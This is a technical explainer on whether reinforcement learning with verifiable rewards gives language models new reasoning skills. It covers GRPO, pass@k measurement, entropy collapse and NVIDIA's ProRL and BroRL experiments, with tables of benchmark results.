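# Evidence that reinforcement learning gives language models skills their starting models lack

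## What a starting model can already do, and how reinforcement learning changes it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it make attempts and rewarding the ones that work. Developers of language models use it to improve performance in mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check an answer, and it is the main technique behind "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers broadly agree that these models score higher after the training, but they disagree about why. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did most to establish the view that the training only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Other researchers have run experiments meant to show that a model can gain a skill it lacked at the start. Judging those experiments requires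 some knowledge of how the training works and of what it means to say that a model "cannot" solve a problem, which is difficult to define.

### From raw text to a starting model

Language models are first pretrained on an enormous body of text. Pretraining adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a maths question, the continuation may be a solution or rambling.

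Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples. Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model. Distillation fine-tunes a "student" model to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger "teacher" model. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

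Reinforcement learning can begin from any of these. The starting model is the one a given run begins from, and it is often not a base model.

### One step of GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's own answers, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests, and the training makes correct answers more likely. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A single step goes like this:

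1. The model writes a group of G complete answers, or rollouts, to the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem; 8 or 16 is common in later work.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward r, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than its group.
4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable.

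The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needed a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group's average reward instead. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still states the formula in the same form.

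Training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. If four rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If only one succeeds, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38.

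If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then exactly 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update. Penalizing wrong answers does not change this. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, gives wrong answers a reward of −1, but when every rollout fails, the mean is also −1 and the differences are still 0. Groups in which every rollout succeeds also contribute nothing. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full.

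How often a group of attempts contains a success depends on the model's success rate. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so only about one group in 63 gives the model anything to learn from. At one in a million, it is about one group in 62,500. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises *DAPO* for this, describing hard problems under a fixed group size as "statistically destined to yield no signal". The model can still learn to solve a problem it practically never solves if training on easier problems raises its success rate on the hard one, or if the reward is dense, meaning that it also gives credit for partial success and so separates one failure from another. With a binary reward and no easier problems to train on, GRPO has practically nothing to learn from.

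GRPO also slows the growth of rare behaviour by clipping its updates. The incentive to raise a token's probability stops once that probability has grown by a set proportion, usually 20%. In *DAPO*'s example, a token at 1% can rise to 1.2% before the incentive disappears, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. These increases compound over many updates, and designers of long runs have loosened the limit, but an unlikely first step in a solution still starts at a disadvantage.

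### Rejection fine-tuning, the usual comparison

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a simpler method that uses the same checker. The experimenter samples many answers from the starting model, discards the wrong ones, and trains the model to imitate the rest. RFT is a natural control for reinforcement learning because both train the model on correct answers it wrote itself. If RFT produces the same gain, we don't need anything specific to reinforcement learning to explain it.

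Ordinary RFT samples its data once, from the starting model, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it changes, so it can build on successes that became possible only partway through training. GRPO also makes failed answers less likely, while RFT ignores them. *DeepSeekMath* separated these two effects by also training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with online RFT, which samples from the current model. Online RFT matched ordinary RFT early in training and clearly outperformed it later, and GRPO beat both. This suggests that fresh sampling and negative feedback each help. It is only weak evidence about new skills, since all the methods were raising scores on familiar school and competition mathematics. Like GRPO, RFT can't learn from a problem if none of the sampled answers is correct, because it has nothing to imitate.

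### Measuring what a model can reach

Average accuracy is a poor guide to what a model is capable of producing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a model that never solves it look alike on an ordinary test. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

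If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 0.1%. The chance of at least one success is about 12% with 128 samples, about 64% with 1,024, and above 98% with 4,096. The same model can therefore look incapable or nearly perfect depending on the sampling budget, the number of answers drawn per problem.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that the field still uses. The experimenter draws n samples, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

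$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then averages over problems. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 200 samples, one of them correct, and k = 100, the estimate is 50%, because the correct sample is equally likely to fall inside or outside the chosen hundred. The tempting shortcut, plugging the observed rate of 0.5% into the first formula, gives 39%. Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut is biased.

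*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on their curves, so at that k, which their main claim relies on, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. On AIME 2024, a competition exam of 30 questions, one lucky sample can then raise the score by 3.3 percentage points. Results also depend on sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since varied attempts help more when only one has to succeed.

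### Why "never solved" depends on the budget

A language model picks each token using a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into probabilities and never outputs exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite answer the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability. Many tests restrict generation with top-p sampling, which at each position keeps only the most likely tokens, often those making up 95% of the probability, and drops the rest. An answer that needs a dropped token cannot appear in such a test, however many samples the experimenter draws, even though the model itself gives it a small chance.

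So a count of zero only ever sets an upper limit. After n independent failures, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$u_n = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to 3/n. For 1,024 samples that is about 0.3%. For 8,192 it is about 0.04%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% will, as the earlier sum implies, draw a blank in 1,024 attempts more than a third of the time.

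Taking too few samples can make a starting model seem unable to solve problems that it can solve. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that the model, which was trained with reinforcement learning, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model had failed in 64 samples. Failing all 64 rules out only success rates above about 4.6% per sample, at 95% confidence. According to the website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the starting model solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120 when researchers kept sampling.

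According to the website, whether a starting model already has an ability depends on how likely it is to show it. If any positive probability counted, random typing could prove theorems and no training could ever add anything. Typing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a given 200-token answer about once in 10^895 tries. With millions of samples, reinforcement learning might find a correct answer that has a chance of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but it almost certainly won't find one that has a chance of one in 10 billion. The useful question is therefore whether the starting rate was high enough for training to find the behaviour and amplify it. Researchers disagree partly because they draw the line between a rare behaviour and a new skill in different places.

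### The sharpening view

The sharpening view holds that reinforcement learning only raises the probability of solutions the starting model already produces. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported a similar pattern in one instruction-tuned model on two benchmarks. Training made the model's most frequent answer more accurate but did not improve pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested the idea much more widely. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions trained by GRPO, on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. They also tested two code-writing models and one that reasons about images.

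The results were similar across all of these. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher, often by a wide margin. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and in many cases overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained one at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

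Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and followed GRPO for 450 steps:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
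| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy rises sharply while pass@256 barely changes at first, as expected from sharpening. The stronger claim, that training shrinks the set of solvable problems, seems less secure. At 150 steps, three of the six algorithms compared scored slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test at k = 256, and all six scored above it on MATH500. The clear decline comes later, after the model has gone through the same 2,000 problems nearly 29 times, and such a narrow training set may account for part of it.

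When k is large, a model might reach a correct answer by lucky guessing, particularly on AIME, where every answer is a whole number. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, excluding one ambiguous case. Coding problems showed the same trend, and code that must pass every test is nearly impossible to guess. The researchers also argue that the trained model's solutions are already fairly probable under the base model, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a given model, on 16 responses to each of only two problems.

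Wu and colleagues mathematically model an idealised form of sharpening, in which training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor and leaves the relative odds among correct answers unchanged. With a factor of 1,000, a success rate of 0.1% becomes 50%, but a rate of one in 10 billion becomes only one in 10 million. Pass@k can never fall under this rule, so where coverage shrinks, something besides pure sharpening must be responsible, perhaps updates made for one problem disturbing the answers to another.

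For these models, most of the improvement on mathematics and code seems to come from making occasional successes dependable. This does not show that reinforcement learning can do nothing else. Yue and colleagues say on their website that they are not claiming this, and that larger models and more data could change the result. In a later conference talk, they reported that the pattern held in a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a near-frontier model. But pretraining covers mathematics and code heavily, so a base model is likely to have some successes that training can make more frequent. To test whether reinforcement learning can create a skill, experiments have to use tasks where the base model's success rate is as close to zero as anyone can measure, and they probably have to train for longer.

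### Where the run begins

Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning in the same study, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns it learned from its teacher. The choice of starting model therefore matters, and the labels in the literature are unreliable. Yue and colleagues used true base models for mathematics, but their code runs started from an instruction-tuned model and a distilled one. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a very long training run, calls the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B its initial base model, and Wu and colleagues also call it "base".

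A distilled starting model has already learned from a teacher that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. If the distilled model solves a problem once in 1,000 samples, that ability may come as much from the teacher as from pretraining. If it never solves the problem, the original base model might still have done so, because fine-tuning can make some answers rarer. A comparison with the distilled model can show what a particular run of reinforcement learning added, but an experimenter has to sample from the base model too before saying that the skill was absent after pretraining.

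## NVIDIA's prolonged training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model

Yue and colleagues stopped their own training at 450 steps, but new skills might take longer to appear. Researchers at NVIDIA tested this by training a small model for about 2,000 steps, and later for more than 3,000, on five kinds of task instead of one. They call the method prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who announced its second version, wanted to get past "re-sampling familiar solutions" and expand what a model can discover.

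Every run in this line of work builds on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The main practical difficulty was keeping the model learning over such long runs.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token. If the model gives each possible token v the probability p(v), the entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

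A model that is evenly split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one of them 99% probability, the entropy is 0.06. Researchers average the entropy over all the positions in many answers.

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy. When a rollout earns a reward, its tokens become more probable, so the model samples them more often and training reinforces them again. The model can settle on a narrow set of answers very early, which researchers call entropy collapse. In one example from *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low.

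Collapse is especially harmful to GRPO. *DAPO* reports that some groups consisted of nearly identical answers, which usually earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Collapse also affects the dispute about new skills, because a model that no longer samples unusual approaches can't be rewarded for one that works. A run that collapses early will look like pure sharpening, even if reinforcement learning could have done more.

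### Keeping the model exploring

The simplest remedy for entropy collapse is to sample rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied. *Scaling Up RL* compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. At 0.6, rewards and AIME 2024 scores deteriorated early in training. At 1.2, rewards started lower but rose steadily and overtook those at 0.6. Entropy still fell, so the higher temperature only delayed the collapse.

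NVIDIA therefore also loosened GRPO's usual 20% clipping limit. Following *DAPO*, the researchers kept the limit at 20% for decreases in a token's probability but raised it to 40% for increases. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.4% in one step instead of 1.2%. If it reached the limit every time, it would become ten times as likely in 7 steps instead of 13. Rare tokens therefore have a better chance of becoming common before the model settles on something else. Tightening the limit on decreases to 10% kept entropy higher but gave worse scores, so high entropy isn't useful in itself.

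As in *DAPO*, the researchers also dropped problems that the model always or never solved in a group of rollouts. This matters more as training goes on, because an improving model gets a growing share of problems right in all of their rollouts. In *DAPO*'s tests, this filter raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. The filter can't help with problems the model never solves, because it only replaces them with more useful ones.

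Another remedy penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_θ is the current model and π_ref is the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how much that matters. The reference still gives varied answers, so abandoning most of them in favour of a few incurs a cost. NVIDIA used a β of only 0.0001. In its tests, entropy dropped sharply under plain GRPO, while either this penalty or the looser clipping reduced the problem on its own. The final method uses both.

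*DAPO* left out the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. NVIDIA's researchers reply that this applies mostly to base models. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so they saw more value in keeping it stable.

The penalty discourages the model from changing, which is a drawback when the goal is to create new skills. As the model drifts, the penalty grows until it dominates the training objective and the updates shrink. To deal with this, the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. They also cleared the optimizer's state, the running record of past updates that it uses to scale the next one. The penalty then starts again from zero, and after several resets nothing directly holds the model near its original starting point. When the researchers extended their first run without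 a reset, its score on programming problems from the site Codeforces fell sharply, and a reset restored progress.

This combination worked, but some of it may be unnecessary. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same starting model for 4,380 steps with looser clipping but no KL penalty, resets or filtering. Entropy showed no lasting decline, and scores rose smoothly. The resulting model averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.08% for the second version of ProRL, and its training took about half as much computation by the paper's estimate.

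Other evidence suggests that looser clipping is not always enough to keep training stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of failed runs, describes a run in which looser clipping kept entropy stable for a few hundred steps before the model collapsed. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), the looser limit lets through more of the updates that raise entropy, but this only partly offsets the decline. The outcome seems to depend on the rest of the setup. When He and colleagues added a penalty for overlong answers, entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, less than half its usual level, and the AIME 2024 score levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. They could not say which part of their method made it stable, and they trained only on mathematics, so their result doesn't show whether the simpler method would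 match ProRL on other tasks.

High token entropy doesn't guarantee varied answers either. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question on mathematics benchmarks and found that average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after ProRL training, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. That fall is equivalent to going from an even split among 3.7 answers to an even split among 1.9. Some narrowing is welcome, since average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. But token entropy that stays high during training is not evidence that the model is finding new solutions.

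### The training data and the eight runs

The first version of ProRL used about 136,000 problems, all with answers that a program could check:

| Domain | Problems | Reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Binary | Competition problems collected for DeepScaleR |
| Code | 24,000 | Dense | Programming competitions |
| Science | 25,000 | Binary | SCP-116K, problems extracted from existing texts |
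| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Dense | Reasoning Gym, which generates puzzles automatically |
| Instruction-following | 10,000 | Dense | Synthetic requests, such as an essay in three paragraphs |

In the code tasks, a program that passed half the tests earned half the reward. Such partial credit makes code and puzzles more promising than mathematics for developing a new skill. The science problems were less promising because the starting model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, could already solve them. The researchers had kept only the problems on which DeepSeek-R1's answer matched the published one.

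*Scaling Up RL* describes training as a series of eight runs, each continuing from the last. The researchers watched the results and changed the settings when something went wrong:

- Run 1 used every domain except instruction-following and limited the model's context, the text it can work with at once, to about 8,000 tokens. Validation scores rose but deteriorated towards the end.
- Run 2 continued with the same settings after a reset, and scores improved again.
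- Run 3 added instruction-following. It ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping.
- Runs 4 and 5 penalised answers that failed to stop properly. Answers became somewhat shorter, but progress eventually levelled off.
- Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 and included two resets. Scores and answer lengths both rose.
- Run 8 returned to 16 rollouts and extended the context to 16,000 tokens. This helped only slightly on hard mathematics and more in other domains.

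The whole process took about 16,000 GPU hours, or around three weeks on 32 of NVIDIA's H100 processors. NVIDIA reports 2,000 training steps, while He and colleagues count 2,450. With 256 problems per step, 2,000 steps would cover each problem fewer than four times on average, compared with nearly 29 times in Yue and colleagues' training. ProRL therefore differs from their experiment in both the breadth of its data and the length of its training, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences.

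Some of the scores are also less independent than they look. The researchers decided when to reset partly by watching results on AIME 2024, Codeforces, the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the instruction-following benchmark IFEval and a graph-colouring puzzle, and material from all of these also appears in the final evaluation. This probably inflates the results a little, but it could not produce the larger gains on its own.

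### Large gains, especially on puzzles

According to the summary of *Scaling Up RL*, scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction-following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Its results section gives slightly different figures for some of these, including 15.7 points for mathematics.

These figures measure how well the model does on a typical attempt. For mathematics, code and science they are pass@1, estimated from 16 samples per problem. For puzzles and instruction-following they are average rewards, including partial credit. The report contains no pass@k results for larger k, so we can't tell from it whether the starting model would have found the same answers with more attempts. It also compares versions of reinforcement learning only with one another, not with rejection fine-tuning. The gains show that long training can make a small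 model much more accurate across several domains at once, which is consistent with the sharpening view.

Part of the 54.8-point gain on puzzles comes from formatting. The prompts asked the model to put its answer between "answer" tags, but the starting model consistently put it in a box, as is usual for mathematics problems, and scored poorly even on simple arithmetic and algebra. NVIDIA later reported an average puzzle score of 59.06 for the trained model, which implies that the starting model scored only about 4. After training, the model did well on the easier tasks, and the researchers concluded that the format was easy to learn. The gain therefore combines better reasoning with learning where to write the answer, and a fairer baseline would accept an answer in either format.

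Formatting probably doesn't explain all of the gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had covered thinly, and only if the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Pretraining may have covered automatically generated puzzles more thinly than competition mathematics, which could explain the larger gains on puzzles.

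The model often failed to make meaningful progress on harder puzzle categories, such as games, cognition and ARC, which consists of abstract patterns, even with prolonged training. The researchers attributed this to reasoning skills or background knowledge that the starting model lacked, and suggested that it might need more fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning could help.

The researchers also measured all the gains against a distilled starting model, so the scores show what ProRL added to that model, not which skills were missing after pretraining.

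### Version 2 and its claims about new skills

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes the second version, which continued training past 3,000 steps. The researchers lowered the upper clipping limit from 0.4 to 0.28 and returned the context to 8,000 tokens. They reset the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if progress stalled, but no longer cleared the optimizer's state. They also switched a penalty for long answers on and off, for example 100 updates on and 500 off.

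Version 2 also divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the whole batch, whereas GRPO uses the standard deviation of each group. This makes training less sensitive to small groups, but it also reduces the extra weight on rare successes. Under GRPO, a lone success in a group of eight gets 2.65 times the advantage of a success in a group where half succeed, but version 2 reduces this to 1.75 times.

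Training from step 2,000 to step 3,000 helped less than the original 2,000 steps. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the average score rose from 60.14 to 61.69 in mathematics, from 51.43 to 52.00 in code and from 59.06 to 61.29 on puzzles. These scores again measure accuracy, as do those in *ProRL Agent* (2026), which applies the same small KL penalty and problem filtering to models that fix real software bugs. Its 14-billion-parameter model improved from 15.4% to 23.6% on the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified.

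NVIDIA's claim about version 2 that bears most directly on new skills is that ProRL achieved strong results on tasks where the base model, meaning the distilled starting model, "always failed". The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the base model had, which NVIDIA's account does not include. NVIDIA also reports that pass@k kept rising over thousands of steps, but does not give k. An increase at k = 16 could come from making occasional successes more common, but an increase at several thousand would be much harder to explain that way. When Wu and colleagues re-tested both versions with thousands of samples per question on many benchmarks, the trained models lost more solvable questions than they gained, although they still had an advantage on a few types of puzzle.

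NVIDIA also reports that the trained model's answers share fewer word sequences with pretraining data, which it takes as a sign of real innovation. This evidence is weaker because unusual wording can express a familiar method, and solutions to computer-generated puzzles would probably look unlike web text anyway. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't measure how likely the starting model was to write the same solutions.

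### The plateau and many more rollouts

Progress nearly stopped after 3,000 steps. Over 535 more steps of the same training, the code score rose slightly, but the mathematics and puzzle scores ended slightly lower than they had been after the first 225 of those steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause was too few rollouts per problem. Their method, broadened reinforcement learning, increases the number from 16 to 512.

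The probabilities of all possible answers have to add up to 1, so when training makes some answers more likely, others must become less likely. If a correct answer isn't among the sampled rollouts, an update that rewards a different correct answer can lower the probability of the unsampled one.

Liu and colleagues work this out for a single update to the choice of one token. Let Q₊ be the total probability of all correct tokens and Q₋ that of all incorrect ones. A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens that the model sampled, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the tokens it didn't sample. The rewards for correct and incorrect tokens are R_c and R_w, and S adds up the rewards of the sampled tokens, each weighted by its probability. With N samples and a learning rate of η, the total probability of a correct token changes by

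$$\Delta Q_+ = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S)\,Q_- A + (S - R_w)\,Q_+ B + S\,(Q_+ U_- - Q_- U_+)\Big]$$

The term with A comes from encouraging the correct tokens in the sample, and the term with B comes from discouraging the incorrect ones. Neither can be negative, but the term with U₊ and U₋ can, for example when S is positive and much of the correct probability belongs to tokens that the model didn't sample. This term shrinks as the model takes more samples, because fewer tokens are left out. A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of being missed in 16 samples and a 0.6% chance in 512.

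In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of correct tokens grew faster with larger samples. With very large samples, no correct token lost probability. Under the theory, small samples can also be safe if S is close to zero. The theory is much simpler than real training, in which a correct answer takes thousands of tokens and an update for one problem can affect others.

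Even taken at face value, the formula only describes how training can expand a correct behaviour that already has some probability without damaging others. It doesn't explain how a model could acquire a skill from nothing, because if Q₊ is close to zero, every term in the brackets is too. The more relevant benefit of 512 rollouts is catching much rarer successes. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, going from 16 to 512 rollouts raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 40%. This extends what training can find in practice, but 512 rollouts would still almost never include a success on a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts.

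The researchers tested the idea by continuing from the 3,000-step model with each number of rollouts. NVIDIA later extended the larger run to 419 steps:

| Training after 3,000 steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 steps | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
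| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 512 rollouts, 419 steps | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

With 512 rollouts, the model kept improving and did better in slightly less time. This was partly because the processors generated answers almost twice as fast in large groups, and 62% of the samples came from problems with mixed results, compared with 41% before. The plateau was therefore not a hard limit on what this model could learn.

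But the improvement, while statistically significant, was small. After about 140 hours of training with each method, the average advantage in pass@1 across more than 10,000 problems was 0.0033, or a third of a percentage point. The much larger gain in code came after 394 hours, and the researchers have no 16-rollout run of that length to compare it with.

The experiment also changed more than the number of rollouts per problem. Each step of the larger run used 128 problems instead of 512, but 65,536 answers instead of 8,192, and the researchers raised the learning rate to match. Some of the benefit may therefore come from larger batches rather than from more rollouts per problem. A run with 16 rollouts for each of 4,096 problems would help separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only 16 and 512 rollouts per problem.

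The researchers tested the real models only with pass@1, so these results measure accuracy rather than new skills. The scores by puzzle type show little sign of a breakthrough on the hardest puzzles. After 191 steps with 512 rollouts, the average for algorithmic puzzles rose from 55.32 to 59.65. The ARC score rose only from 4.98 to 6.27, while games stayed at about 26 and cognition at about 46.

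## A question-by-question recount of what prolonged training gains and loses

NVIDIA's reports show that the ProRL models succeed more often, but that leaves open whether they can solve anything their starting model couldn't. Wu and colleagues gave the ProRL and starting models thousands of attempts at each question and compared the results question by question. Four of the eight authors (Ximing Lu, Mingjie Liu, Yi Dong and Yejin Choi) also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to play down its achievements.

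### Counting gains and losses

A question counts as solved if at least one sampled answer passes the checker. Comparing the two models puts every question into one of four categories:

- Preserved (P): both models solved it.
- Gained (E, for "expansion"): only the trained model solved it.
- Lost (S, for "shrinkage"): only the starting model solved it.
- Never solved: neither model did.

For models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers drew 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and 2,048 to each question in science, coding, factual recall and general reasoning. They drew half as many for 14-billion-parameter models and left out one coding benchmark.

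| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 1 (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL version 2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Wu and colleagues summarise such counts with several rates. For version 2 of ProRL, these are:

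$$\text{retention} = \frac{P}{P+S} = \frac{2388}{2563} = 93.2\%$$

$$\text{discovery} = \frac{E}{P+E} = \frac{48}{2436} = 2.0\%$$

$$\text{net change} = \frac{E-S}{P+E+S} = \frac{48-175}{2611} = -4.9\%$$

The trained model could therefore still solve most of the questions its starting model could, and only one in 50 of the questions it solved was new. A fourth rate, the harmonic mean of retention and discovery, is 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so this rate mostly reflects the low discovery rate.

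The discovery rate makes the gains look smaller than another measure might, because the starting model had left only 841 questions unsolved. Version 2 solved 48 of those (5.7%) and no longer solved 175 of the 2,563 that the starting model had solved (6.8%). These percentages are much closer than the counts, even though the unsolved questions were presumably the hardest.

The two ProRL versions also solved the same number of questions, 2,436. Version 2, which had about 1,000 more training steps and some changed settings, had 12 more gains and 12 more losses than version 1. These benchmarks therefore provide no evidence that longer training expanded what the model could solve.

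### How reliable the counts are

Some of these changes are probably noise. Even if training had changed nothing, two rounds of sampling would give different results on some of the questions that a model solves only once in thousands of attempts. Chance could explain some of the 48, but it would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of 48 to 175.

The counts also depend on how many samples each question gets. When Wu and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on mathematics with only 256 samples per question, it gained 83 questions and lost 104. Many of those gains might disappear with more samples.

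Lucky guesses may inflate the number of losses, because the checkers often grade only the final answer. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances matter when a model gets thousands of tries. ProRL's starting model gives more varied final answers than the trained model, so it has more chances to reach the right one by accident. SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, accounts for 26 of version 1's 163 losses and 3 of its 36 gains, and those changes are weak evidence about reasoning.

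The choice of questions also affects the balance of gains and losses. The 3,404 questions do not include the Reasoning Gym puzzles, on which ProRL improved most. Wu and colleagues tested some of those puzzles separately.

### Three patterns on puzzles

For each puzzle, the table compares one attempt with the largest budget reported:

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Starting model | ProRL |
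|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| 20-vertex graph colouring | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. On the hard version, the trained model is far more dependable, but the starting model solves every puzzle given enough attempts. The dice puzzles are a more extreme case, as the starting model scored zero with up to four attempts per puzzle and 32% with 128, but solved all of them within 8,192.

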